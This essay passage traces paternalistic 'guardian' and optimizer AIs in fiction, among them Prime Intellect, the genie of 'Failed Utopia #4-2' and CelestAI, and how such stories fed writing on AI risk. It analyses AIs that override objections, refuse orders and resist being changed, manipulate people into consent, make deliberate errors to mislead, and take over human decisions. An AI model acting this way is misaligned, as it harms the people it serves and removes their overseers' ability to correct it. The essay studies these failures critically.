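There is a danger in telling contented people that their contentment doesn't count. The humanoids could use the same argument in reverse. They might say that Underhill likes driving only because he grew up among cars, and they would be right. Circumstances shape every preference, including the preference for reality. A hedonist could even say that people despise the experience machine as the fox despises the grapes, because they can't have it.

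So showing that circumstances produced a wish can't be enough to discredit it. Another test is whether the wish survives once the person knows the alternatives and could have them. The passengers' attachment to their chairs fails that test within a day or two. Chip's neighbours can't be tested until somebody reduces their dose, and Sledge never can be, because the surgeons removed whatever he would have needed to reconsider. That seems a large part of what was wrong with the operation, whoever ordered it and however happy it made him.

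The test does not rule out the choice of someone who knows exactly what the machine is, is under no pressure, and wants to go in, because that preference has not adapted to anything. The 42 per cent of Weijers's respondents who would accept a place at least say they are such people, and in the online story *Friendship is Optimal* (2012) the machine asks for consent before it alters anyone's mind. Anyone who wants to keep such people out has to argue that reality is good for them whether they want it or not, and then, if they are still not persuaded, decide whether to keep them out against their will.

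## Optimizer utopias and the limits of a written goal

An optimizer utopia is a story in which a machine of near-unlimited power remakes the world to maximize a stated account of human good. Williamson's humanoids have to win over a town one household at a time, and anyone who hates them can at least try to destroy their brain. An optimizer can rearrange matter or copy minds into a computer, so people can't slow it down by refusing to sign a contract, and a poor result can't be due to a lack of money or staff. The outcome for people depends almost entirely on what the programmer wrote. The programmers in these stories add mostly sensible safeguards, but things still go wrong.

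### The Three Laws without a limit

Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and put online in 2002, gives Asimov's Three Laws to a machine that can do almost anything. Its programmer, Lawrence, builds the laws so deeply into his computers that the army cannot strip them out. His best computer, Prime Intellect, is only weeks old when a man with a rifle disrupts one of its television appearances. It then refuses to appear in public with Lawrence. When he threatens to order it to, it replies that it cannot obey because his safety comes first. Lawrence is annoyed and rather proud. He considers deleting the link it has made between live television and snipers, but leaves it alone.

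Then Prime Intellect works out how to use its chips to move matter at a distance. (Williams explains in *Technical Background* that he had to assume the universe is a big computer.) Lawrence sees what might follow and tries to add three rules to the First Law. Prime Intellect accepts the first two, which forbid it to alter a person without permission or to read a person's mind to understand or predict him. It rejects the third, which would forbid it to manipulate a person's surroundings without permission, because that rule conflicts with something the First Law is already making it do.

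It is hard to say at which step Prime Intellect stops being a good doctor. In a hospital less than two kilometres away, a nurse has given a huge overdose of morphine to Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and riddled with cancer. Prime Intellect restarts her heart and removes the morphine, then the tumours, without asking her permission. Lawrence had ranked breaking his new rules as less serious than causing a death, which presumably explains why the rules don't hold it back. It needs more capacity to keep her alive and study medicine at the same time, so it copies itself into some spare silicon. Then it reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline is mostly suffering from old age, which will kill everyone else too. It also makes every nuclear weapon on Earth useless, since it can see no reason to keep them.

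Prime Intellect eventually moves all of humanity into a simulated world, an event that people call the Change. Nobody there stays dead, and everyone gets more or less what they ask for. Nearly six centuries later, some people are so desperate for something to happen that they arrange to die painfully. These "Death Jockeys", including a rejuvenated Caroline, sign contracts so that the machine will let them die even if they change their minds halfway through. It resurrects them afterwards.

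Lawrence's rule about minds has a loophole. Prime Intellect is not allowed to work out which neurons do what, but a person can order it to stimulate a particular neuron, because that is just an instruction about a physical object. A patient person can find the neurons that give pleasure and have the machine stimulate them for ever. Some people have done this and never do anything else. Lawrence wrote the rule to stop the machine from meddling with people's minds, and did not foresee that they might use the machine to do it themselves.

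Williams, in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, says that people in the novel's world lack growth. He compares them with card counters he had known at casinos, who found their first million a grand adventure and the second a grind. He thinks people enjoy even a Rubik's Cube because finishing it changes them. Everyone in the novel has run out of ways to grow that interest them. Caroline has nothing to struggle against, and Lawrence can't do the one task he cares about, fixing the computer.

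He can't do it because Prime Intellect now lets him inspect its mind but not change it, since a change might lead to harm. Sledge made the humanoids' rule permanent on purpose, while Lawrence got the same result without deciding to, because his machine followed its First Law strictly. Williams still blames him, because he briefly could have gone to the basement and tripped the circuit breakers. Williams also thinks Lawrence's laws were good enough for a demonstration of machine intelligence but badly designed for a god, because they deal with people's immediate desires and contain no wider ethics.

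### A hundred and seven precautions

"Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) is a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence. Lawrence wrote his extra rules in a few minutes, in shock, but the programmer in this story had years. The story calls him a "wise fool" and his machine a genie. He wanted people to be happy, and while the machine was young and weak, it asked him how to make them happy. When it innocently suggested drugs, pleasant lies, and lives arranged from outside, he added precautions against them. He had given it 107 precautions by the time it grew up, which took about three hours.

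Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell with a young body, his missing fingertip restored and his wedding ring gone. A very beautiful woman is with him, and she says she was born five minutes ago. The machine appears as a withered old figure and explains that men and women can make each other somewhat happy but don't fit perfectly, and that it does not want to alter their minds to improve the fit. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and has created ideal companions for both. Stephen will stay young, his injuries will heal, and he will thrive on a diet of cake. He will not see his wife Helen or their daughter for a very long time.

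The machine fully understands Stephen's objection. It tells him that it can predict every argument he will make and knows how people would have wanted things to turn out, but that it was "not programmed to care." In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the human because its only goal is what is good for her, and she knows more about that than it does. Yudkowsky's machine already knows what Stephen wants and is pursuing something else. The wise fool left out any rule against overriding people's objections because he thought people could be wrong about what would make them happy. He was right about that, but Stephen lost his marriage because the rule was missing.

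A list of prohibitions works badly on a maximizer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine scores its options by how happy they would make Stephen. Rewiring his brain scores 100, a life of pleasant lies 97, Mars with a perfect companion 93, and good health at home with Helen 80. The wise fool has banned the two highest options, so the machine sends Stephen to Mars. If separating families were also banned, the machine would choose the next option down, which might be Helen at 80 or something at 91 that nobody has thought of yet. The programmer has to foresee every bad option that scores above the good one, and a more inventive machine will find more of them.

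A single general clause can also fail. In the discussion under the story, one reader proposed wishing for a future in which he would not regret the wish, even when fully informed. Others replied that the genie could grant this by removing his capacity for regret or, more easily, by squashing him.

One of the precautions partly works. The machine must cease to exist once ninety per cent of humanity has asked it to die. The figure is 89.8 per cent when Stephen makes his request, and the machine is gone moments later. But people ask for its death only after they have seen what it has done, and the clause doesn't require it to undo any of that, so everyone is still separated from their families after it is gone.

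Yudkowsky had meant the world to be a failure, but some readers told him it didn't sound so bad. One thought the machine had left the men a noble quest, since they could rebuild science and fly back to their wives. Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it, and whether as many women would defend the same story told about Helen. The story gives the defenders some support, because the machine forecasts that people will be considerably happier from about a week after the move, and nothing in the story suggests it is wrong. But the machine's goal doesn't account for Stephen's love for Helen in particular. He doesn't want a better wife, just as he presumably wouldn't want a better daughter.

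### Consent, and what it does to persuasion

Stanisław Lem, the Polish science fiction writer, had already made fun of the obvious rule to add, that the machine must ask first, in his 1950s story "The Twenty-Fourth Voyage", from *The Star Diaries*. His space traveller, Ijon Tichy, lands on a planet where shining discs lie in neat patterns. He learns that the inhabitants had automated their factories, leaving the workers to starve without wages while goods piled up unsold. The inhabitants then commissioned a machine to bring order to their society, on condition that it respected everybody's liberty. It built a palace, and it turns anyone who enters into a disc and adds him to the pattern. People enter freely, and few are left by the time Tichy arrives.

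Lem's machine keeps its promise about liberty to the letter, but the promise covers only whether people enter freely. It doesn't cover what happens to them afterward or whether they had a better alternative, which a starving worker probably did not.

Iceman's online novel *Friendship is Optimal* (2012) makes the offer much more attractive. Hanna, an expert on artificial intelligence who runs a games studio, gets a contract to produce an online game based on the *My Little Pony* cartoons. She builds a machine called CelestAI to run the game and play its ruling princess. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, CelestAI's basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies, and this "will be completely consensual." CelestAI becomes enormously capable and offers to let people emigrate to Equestria, a simulated world. It scans a person's brain, destroying it,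 and the person wakes up there as a pony, among companions designed to suit them. It cannot do this, or alter anyone's mind afterwards, without their consent.

The goal is better than most in this kind of fiction because "values" covers more than pleasure. Someone who wants difficult mathematics or a hard-won victory can have them, unlike the people in the cells of Gunn's computer. The ponies are an absurd restriction, though perhaps not a terrible one. The safeguard causes more serious trouble.

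Take an invented case. A woman called Margaret scores 40 on CelestAI's measure while she lives outside, and would score 90 inside. After a neutral description of the offer, there is a 0.10 chance that she would say yes. If p is the chance of a yes, the score CelestAI can expect from her is

p × 90 + (1 − p) × 40 = 40 + 50p.

With p at 0.10, this comes to 45. If CelestAI can raise p to 0.95 by persuading her, it comes to 87.5. Persuasion is the machine's best tool because it isn't allowed to force her.

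| What the machine does | Chance of a yes | Score outside | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the offer neutrally | 0.10 | 40 | 45 |
| Describes it neutrally and improves life outside | 0.10 | 80 | 81 |
| Persuades her | 0.95 | 40 | 87.5 |
| Persuades her and improves life outside | 0.95 | 80 | 89.5 |
| Persuades her and lets life outside decay | 0.999 | 10 | 89.9 |
| Takes her by force | – | – | 90 |

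Without the consent rule, the machine would take Margaret by force and score 90. For a machine that can't persuade anyone, the rule makes a difference of 45 points, so it leaves the decision with her. For one that can persuade nearly everyone, the difference is only 2.5. The rule protects her only if the machine is bad at persuading her, and CelestAI is good at persuasion. TV Tropes describes it as able to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree to emigrate, however reluctant they were at first, and gives its manipulation of a character called Lars as an example.

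The table also shows that once the machine is persuasive, letting the outside world fall apart scores slightly better than looking after it. Hardly anyone stays behind by then, so how they live barely affects the total, and the collapse frightens a few more of them into leaving. The figures are invented, and the margin between those two rows is only 0.4, but Defoloce's offshoot *Always Say No* takes place in much this situation. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* page, most people have already emigrated and civilization has all but collapsed, and CelestAI recruits a former soldier called Greg to help it upload as many of the rest as possible. Like Lem's workers, the people who remain are free to refuse, but their alternatives are getting worse.

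### When a yes should count

Not all persuasion is objectionable. If Margaret refuses because she wrongly believes that the scan is agony, CelestAI ought to correct her, and that might raise her chance of agreeing from 0.10 to 0.30. It could then raise the chance to 0.95, without lying, by bringing up the subject on the evening after her sister's funeral or by making sure that her closest friends emigrated first. Her friends' leaving might have a large effect on its own. Weijers's respondents were much more willing to accept a place in an experience machine when their family and friends had already gone, so each person who emigrates makes the next one easier to persuade.

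Asking Margaret afterwards whether she is glad she went would prove very little, because she would be in a world built to please her, talking to the machine that built it. She also couldn't go home if she regretted it, because her brain would no longer exist. A better test would be to show her, before the scan, exactly how CelestAI persuaded her, including the timing and the role of the friends, and then leave her alone for a month. If she still wanted to go, her consent would deserve much more respect. A very capable machine would plan for that month when choosing its methods, but that would be fine, because methods that still work after the person has seen through them are mostly honest arguments.

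It might also be possible to change what the machine gains when someone says yes. Suppose CelestAI's score for Margaret always used the 0.10 chance that she would say yes after a neutral description, whatever she actually decided. It would then gain nothing by persuading her. Its best course would be to improve her life outside, which raises the score from 45 to 81, so it would start repairing the world it had been ready to let decay. But someone would have to decide what counts as a neutral description of paradise, and the machine would no longer have a reason to correct her mistake about the pain.

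Lawrence's permission rule failed differently, because Caroline was unconscious and could not give or refuse permission. She would have died if the rule had required consent in every case. But an exception for emergencies leaves the machine to decide what counts as an emergency, and Prime Intellect included old age.

### Who counts as human

All these goals refer to human beings or people, and the programmer has to define the term. Lawrence defined "human" to exclude animals and aliens. At the time of the Change, four hundred worlds had alien life, and Prime Intellect made them all inactive. It will not restart them, because the aliens might one day learn to do to humanity what it has done to them. Lawrence calls this "a very small risk of a very great harm," which is also how the humanoids reasoned about needles. If the goal gives no weight to the aliens' lives, any risk to humanity is enough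 to justify switching them off.

CelestAI does much the same with a definition that Hanna supplied. It turns the Earth into computing material, spreads to other planets, and treats any inhabitants who don't meet the definition as more material. Hanna was thinking about customers when she gave it the goal "satisfy values through friendship and ponies", and nothing in that goal forbids this.

A wider definition of "human" would have saved the aliens, but the definition also has to specify when someone stops being human. In Williams's simulated world, some people have turned themselves into animals and others have given up bodies altogether. Prime Intellect counts them all as human, apparently because each began in a human body and still wants things. Caroline notices that this is circular, since the laws tell the machine to serve human beings and it has come to define a human being as something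 it serves. Prime Intellect doubts whether people who do nothing but stimulate their own pleasure centres are still human, because they have stopped interacting with the world.

Caroline destroys the simulated world by adding to those doubts. Lawrence can check Prime Intellect's Action Potential, which is the harm from taking an action divided by the harm from not taking it. When the number falls below one, Prime Intellect has to act. The Action Potential for undoing the Change was 37 until Caroline drove a woman called AnneMarie insane, when it fell to about 12. It is 4.6 by the time Caroline sees it. She tells Prime Intellect that she has not considered herself human since the Change, and the number drops to 3.8. She then says that people like AnneMarie will never be human again and that, given eternity, everybody will become like them. The number settles at 1.12. It falls to 1.002 when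 Lawrence says he agrees with her, and to 0.999 when he asks Prime Intellect to start stimulating his pleasure centre.

She has mostly moved people from one side of the fraction to the other, and has given the machine hardly any new facts. To simplify with invented numbers, suppose that undoing the Change would kill 460 human beings, and that leaving it in place has already turned 100 others into something else. The ratio is 4.6. If the machine now decides that 180 of the 460 are no longer human, it subtracts them from the top and adds them to the bottom, and the ratio becomes 280 to 280. The fate of everyone alive depends on the machine's definition of a human, and according to Lawrence it has never worked out the edges of that definition.

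The horror game *SOMA* (2015) is about a machine with less power and an even vaguer idea of what it is looking after. A comet has wiped out life on the surface, and the last survivors are in a research station on the sea floor. The station's computer, the WAU, tries to keep humanity going with what it has. It wires one dying woman to machinery that breathes for her. It also loads scans of people's brains into robots, some of which cannot see their own metal bodies and insist that they are flesh and blood. The WAU partly succeeds if success is measured by heartbeats or working copies of human minds.

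The player's character, Simon, is also a scan, running in a diving suit with a corpse in it, yet he thinks, jokes and grieves like anybody else. In his case the WAU has produced a person and not merely preserved life. In others it has produced something dreadful, and it doesn't seem able to tell the difference. The player can choose whether to destroy the WAU. Doing so ends a great deal of misery, but perhaps also removes the last thing on Earth that could produce another person like Simon.

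### Whether CelestAI's world is good

In *MLP*, his review of the cartoon series, the essayist Gwern Branwen reckons that readers of *Friendship is Optimal* divide evenly between those who see a utopia and those who see a horrifying dystopia. This is an impression, not a survey result, but the disagreement has lasted. TV Tropes complains that some fans needed to be told that the story was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. By contrast, *my favorite depiction of utopia*, an online post about what a good future might look like, lists both *Friendship is Optimal* and "Failed Utopia #4-2" among worlds that are utopian or close to it.

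The defenders can point out that emigrants don't die or fall ill, have friends, and do things they find worth doing. Nobody drugs them, and CelestAI asks before it changes them. Their lives are far better than the lives most people have had, and a horrified reader might ask how much of the horror comes from the emigrants becoming ponies. Yudkowsky argued in *Eutopia is Scary* that even a successful future would shock people from the present if they landed in it without time to adapt. If so, a reader's horror doesn't show that something has gone wrong.

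CelestAI's defenders can also point to the alternatives. *Friendship is Optimal*, a post on the forum of a science fiction setting called the Eldraeverse, notes that other people in the story are trying to build self-improving machines. It argues that, compared with everyone who meddles with such things, humanity was absurdly lucky to get a machine that keeps most people in existence as recognizable descendants of themselves. The post still calls for tighter rules on consent. This is probably the defenders' strongest argument, though it shows only that CelestAI is a good result for a reckless world.

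Chatoyance's novel *Caelum est Conterrens*, whose Latin title means roughly "Heaven is terrifying", gives the sympathetic view at length. It follows a woman named Síofra through her decision to emigrate and the very long life that follows. Chatoyance takes seriously the fear that whoever wakes up in Equestria is only a copy, and the question of what to do with unlimited time. Some minds keep growing until their old selves would hardly recognize them, and others forget a good stretch of life and live it again.

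Williams had reached a similar idea more pessimistically. He thought that immortals who kept growing would run out of room, so any lasting utopia would need some managed "un-growth", such as gradual forgetting, which people would find unpleasant. In his last chapter, Lawrence and Caroline find themselves in an empty wilderness, apparently mortal, and discover that another day of life is worth working for. Williams suggests a second reading in which Prime Intellect is still working, but has learned that it can't rely on what people think they need and is giving them hardship for their own good. If so, it has restored the missing value by becoming more paternalistic than before.

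CelestAI's critics can grant that the ponies are happy and still object that people agreed to go because a machine with every advantage over them wanted them to, and that the same machine decides what counts as satisfying a value. CelestAI has taken the sea apart, so somebody who wanted whales to go on living there can only have simulated whales or agree to stop minding. Nobody will ever be able to revise the goal, which Hanna wrote to suit a toy company.

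Even if the defenders are right about every emigrant, their case covers only those whom CelestAI recognizes as human. CelestAI also consumed other planets, and if their inhabitants mattered, it may have killed far more people than it saved, without asking any of them for consent. A defender can correctly reply that a better definition of "human" would have spared them, but that does not justify what CelestAI did with the definition it had.

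## How the stories entered technical and philosophical writing on AI

Yudkowsky posted "Failed Utopia #4-2" on a blog where he also argued in nonfiction about how powerful machines could go wrong. Williamson, Gunn and Levin didn't write such arguments, so it is harder to tell whether they influenced anyone who did. Many AI researchers grew up on science fiction, so a warning in a book from 2014 may derive from a similar one in a magazine from 1947. Sometimes there is documentary evidence of this influence, but often the documents show only that two people had the same worry.

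### Four grades of evidence

Evidence of influence comes in four grades. The strongest is dual authorship, where one person wrote both a story and a theoretical work about the same problem. The second is explicit citation, where a theorist names a story. The third is a borrowed example, where a theorist took a situation or a word from fiction, perhaps without saying so. The weakest is resemblance, where a theory and a story are only alike. For example, Taylor and Dorin say that Laurence Manning's story "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933) mirrors ideas that Butler had expressed sixty years earlier, but the likeness doesn't show whether Manning had read Butler.

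A missing citation is also weak evidence that a writer wasn't influenced by the stories. In *The Singularity*, the Australian philosopher David Chalmers recalls thinking, as a graduate student in the early 1990s, that machines might design cleverer machines, which would design still cleverer ones. It felt like his own idea, but he thinks others had probably influenced him, since he had certainly come across a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec that discusses it. A theorist who never mentions the humanoids may likewise have read about them when young and forgotten.

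### Wiener and the literal-minded broom

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, named the stories he drew on. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. Draughts-playing programs could already beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. Wiener also warned that machines work faster than people can follow, so by the time anyone notices the harm, it may be too late to stop it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Similarly, a machine trained on war games might win on points even as the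 country was lost.

Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." He illustrated this with tales about magic that grants requests literally. The sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener's third example, the genie and the fisherman from the *Arabian Nights*, fits badly, because that genie has sworn to kill the fisherman and would be just as dangerous if he understood him perfectly. In a 1964 passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), Wiener again compared machines to magic, writing about handing decisions to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine".

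These are explicit citations, but of fairy tales and one Edwardian ghost story. Wiener also credits Butler with predicting that machines might take control of mankind, but he mentions no robot story. "With Folded Hands" had been in print for thirteen years, and the Prime Directive is a good example of a colourful imitation of what its maker wanted, but the documents show only a resemblance. (Wiener had published a novel himself in 1959, *The Tempter*, but it is about a disputed invention, so it doesn't make him a dual author on this subject.)

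Wiener's worry was also somewhat different from Williamson's. The broom and the bottle factory do damage because nobody stops them in time, and a quicker apprentice would have prevented it. Williamson's humanoids give people time to think, explaining their contract and suggesting that they consult a lawyer. Wiener comes closer to Williamson in a passage on slavery, where he says that a master wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient but cannot completely have both. He imagined clever Greek slaves running the lives of their less intelligent Roman owners, much as the humanoids run Underhill's.

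Much later, a reader on LessWrong, an internet forum where people had discussed the risks of AI for years, posted *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* and remarked on how strongly the paper overlapped with the forum's own themes. If other members were equally surprised, the forum had reached many of Wiener's conclusions without him, and theorists could have reached Williamson's without reading his fiction.

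### Asimov among the engineers

Engineers discuss Asimov by name. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the robot stories as one long thought experiment in design and asked whether laws of this kind could control real machines. He thought Asimov had already found most of the difficulties. In one story, a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it because nobody has told it how firmly a human would pull. In another, a man tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot to serve it, and the robots poison someone without either knowing it is doing harm.

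Clarke added that if a robot guard has to stand still until it hears its name, an intruder might disable it by telling it to wait. He also inferred that for the stories to make sense, Asimov's robots must be obeying further laws that make them do their jobs, stop them from building robots without the laws, and settle which robots take orders from which. With these additions, the laws lost the simplicity that had been most of their appeal. Clarke expected that any attempt to write such laws for real machines would end in "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

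Clarke devoted a section to paternalism. Robots under the original Three Laws have a limited autonomy that people allow them, but under the Zeroth Law they judge that they can decide what humanity needs better than anyone else can. They eventually conclude that choosing between groups of people isn't enough and that they must shape people too. Clarke also saw that a later culture might struggle to change the values of machines it inherited, especially if those values were spread throughout the system rather than written down in one place. Sledge's successors would have had this problem even if he had wanted to help them.

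Clarke says that the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" make deliberate errors so that people will think them fallible and believe that humans still have a role. In Asimov's story, however, Susan Calvin explains the errors as a way to ease the Machines' enemies out of their jobs. Clarke's version would make the Machines more considerate, and it would fit their habit of protecting people's pride, but it wouldn't explain why the errors affect those particular men.

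He advised designers to build systems that require users to keep using their own expertise and that don't present their output with more authority than it deserves.

Clarke also repeats a claim that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. Engelberger was born in 1925 and the book came out in 1950, so if he was a teenager, he must have read the stories in magazines. Since a factory arm that lifts hot castings doesn't need the First Law, Asimov seems to have influenced his choice of career more than his designs.

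Later engineers have mostly cited Asimov to disagree with him. The anthology *Machine Ethics* reprints *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* immediately before a chapter on why the Three Laws are unacceptable as a basis for the subject. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) proposed replacement laws, the first of which puts the duty on the people who deploy a robot. They also date *I, Robot* to 1947, three years too early, so citing the book doesn't guarantee that a writer went back to it. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) turns fictional machines' decisions into multiple-choice questions. In one, the machine can ask its makers to clarify its conflicting directives, run a small experiment, or override its limits to reach what it considers the best outcome. In the original, it overrode them.

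### Complexity and fragility

Yudkowsky wrote both fiction and analysis of AI. His essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that keeps resetting events until a chosen condition comes true. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets the pump to move her far from the building's centre, so a gas main explodes and hurls her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with dreadful injuries, and he would have to keep adding conditions. Yudkowsky concluded that a genie is safe only if it already judges outcomes as the wisher does.

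*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) calls the general idea the complexity of value thesis. The thesis holds that every current moral theory is too simple, and that a powerful machine built on any of them would bring disaster by ignoring whatever the theory left out. The paper also quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between technical failure, in which the machine doesn't work as its builders expected, and philosophical failure, in which they built the wrong thing, so it would help nobody even if it worked. The distinction suits these stories well. Sledge's failure was philosophical, and better engineering made it worse.

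"Value Is Fragile" (2009) makes the stronger claim that leaving out a single value can destroy nearly all the worth of the future. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine that had every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. He thought the loss would be this great for more than one value, but not for every value.

Sotala and Yampolskiy raise the natural objection that a machine that respected most human values might do well enough. Yudkowsky's story "Failed Utopia #4-2" gives this objection some support, because the loss of Stephen's family, though terrible, doesn't make his future worthless. Although Yudkowsky published the story in the same month as "Value Is Fragile", it is better evidence that human values are complex than that they are fragile.

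The same person wrote the essay on wishes and the story, and the essay came more than a year earlier, so the theory seems to have shaped the fiction. Fiction at least partly shaped the theory in "Amputation of Destiny" (2008), where Yudkowsky discusses Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich and free society that enormously capable Minds look after. The Minds forbid people very little, but Yudkowsky objected that people no longer matter much to their own future because the Minds make the important decisions. His objection would apply even to a caretaker that wasn't paternalistic.

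### Where Bostrom's smile came from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for fulfilling the words of a goal in a way that the people who set it would reject. In his first example, a machine whose goal is to make us smile paralyses our facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they instead ask it to make us happy, it puts electrodes in our pleasure centres. Bostrom writes that the machine may know this isn't what the programmers meant, but its goal is to make us happy, not to do what they meant.

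This could be a summary of Gunn's *The Joy Makers*, and Yudkowsky's withered genie gives Stephen much the same answer. But the smile was probably borrowed from an argument between researchers over a real design, rather than from Gunn. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, and treat human happiness as their own reward. Yudkowsky replied in a 2008 book chapter that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard eventually published a paper called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column".

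The image of electrodes in the brain comes from both research and fiction. Researchers in the 1950s found that rats would press a lever again and again to stimulate parts of their own brains. Larry Niven later wrote stories about "wireheads", people addicted to an electric current in the brain's pleasure centre. Writers on AI now use "wireheading" for a machine or a person that seizes control of its own reward, and most people who use the word no longer connect it with fiction.

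Bostrom cites Asimov explicitly, but he does so to reject a method, and his own argument does not depend on the stories. He remarks that it is embarrassing for our species that the Three Laws remained the state of the art for over half a century, and suggests that Asimov probably designed them to fail in interesting ways.

### Enfeeblement and its films

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also worked on the off-switch game, quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a separate discussion of enfeeblement, he compares the danger to life aboard the ship in *WALL-E* and cites Forster's "The Machine Stops".

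Russell's argument doesn't depend on either story. He estimates that about a hundred billion people have spent a trillion person-years learning what their civilization knows and passing it on, because it would otherwise have been lost. Once machines can store and use that knowledge, people no longer have a practical reason to learn it or pass it on. Some might still study medicine for pleasure, but patients wouldn't need them to become doctors. Well-designed machines could refuse to do too much for people, as good parents do, but Russell worries that people would prefer machines that don't refuse.

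In a 2022 paper, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika explicitly compared enfeeblement to *WALL-E*. The following year they and Thomas Woodside wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which says more about competition. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that lets machines decide, so managers hand over control even if they would all rather not. *The Veto Variable* quotes the overview's description of the result, in which people lose control "not from a violent coup by AIs" but through a gradual slide into dependence. The overview also includes short fictional scenarios that Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote to illustrate each kind of risk.

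Something similar can happen even if machines only give advice. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe worries about APACHE, a computer system that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust it, they may follow its recommendations automatically, until disagreeing becomes hard to justify and the system is in effect making the clinical decisions. Asimov's Machines rule in much the same way. A doctor who overrules the system and loses a patient can't point to its recommendation in her defense, as she could if she had followed it.

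*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the worry from skills to institutions. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI can supply what people now supply, that reason weakens, and institutions may serve human interests less and less, even if no machine seizes power. The argument rests on incentives rather than fiction, though it resembles Forster's story, in which the Machine also has no aim of its own. By contrast, *The Veto Variable*, a preprint of August 2026, cites Forster, Williamson and Asimov for earlier depictions of people who are well kept by machines but have no effective authority.

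### A nanny in earnest

Most of this literature treats the guardian machine as a warning, but Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, thought building one might be the best option. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a great many robots. It would delay the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, while people worked out how to make it go well.

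Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, and that progress lets smaller and less skilled groups do more damage while people become less able to watch for it. He thinks a machine that merely keeps order would be much easier to build than one that could be trusted to transform the world. He also considers very long restrictions on technology undesirable. He therefore rejects Colossus's and the humanoids' premise that losing a choice is not a harm. He calls his own proposal odious, says it irritates him, and compares it to government, which he also dislikes and considers necessary.

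The design includes safeguards that the fictional guardians lack. The Nanny would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This safeguard would probably have stopped the machine in "Failed Utopia #4-2", whose victims could object only afterwards. The Nanny would also be open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, and it would have to give up power within 200 years.

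The majority rule still allows a good deal of stifling. Suppose the Nanny bans a hundred risky hobbies, each of which 3 per cent of people enjoy and nobody else cares about. No majority would oppose any of the bans, yet people would lose three hobbies each on average. The time limit is also less reassuring than it sounds. Unlike a human nanny, who leaves when the children have grown up, Goertzel's would hand control to a more intelligent AI. He also suggests that people might launch the Nanny again if they still had no better plan, but after two centuries in its care they might not be in a good position to judge whether they had one.

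Goertzel answers many objections, some more fully than others. To the fear that the Nanny would become a tyrant, he replies that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology, not a law about all intelligent systems. To the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after people have switched the Nanny on, he replies only "Oops." He also admits that there is no perfect way to specify its goals and that it might misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded.

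Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the claim that a nanny would be easier to build. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, they argued that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully trustworthy superintelligence. Goertzel has a partial answer, because his machine would not rapidly redesign itself and so would not have to keep its goals intact through such changes. But Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to be right about the rest, because the machine would still need to work out what billions of people would oppose if they were well informed, which is very close to the problem of writing down what they value.

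Goertzel developed the idea in a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, which also considers a nanny that would prevent the singularity permanently. The 2011 version refers only in passing to the lessons of "SF books and movies" about the dark side of technology, and it mentions no caretaker story. Two commenters immediately thought of Colossus. Another mentioned *Brave New World* and suggested, not entirely as a warning, that people might be wired into ecstasy to keep them out of the way. The link between the Nanny and *Colossus* is therefore a resemblance that readers noticed.

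### What developers tell their models

Companies that build AI systems now publish rules about when a machine should override someone for their own good. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to care about people's long-term well-being but treats paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, the model should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy, so Aurora would get her needles back, probably with some advice on using them safely.

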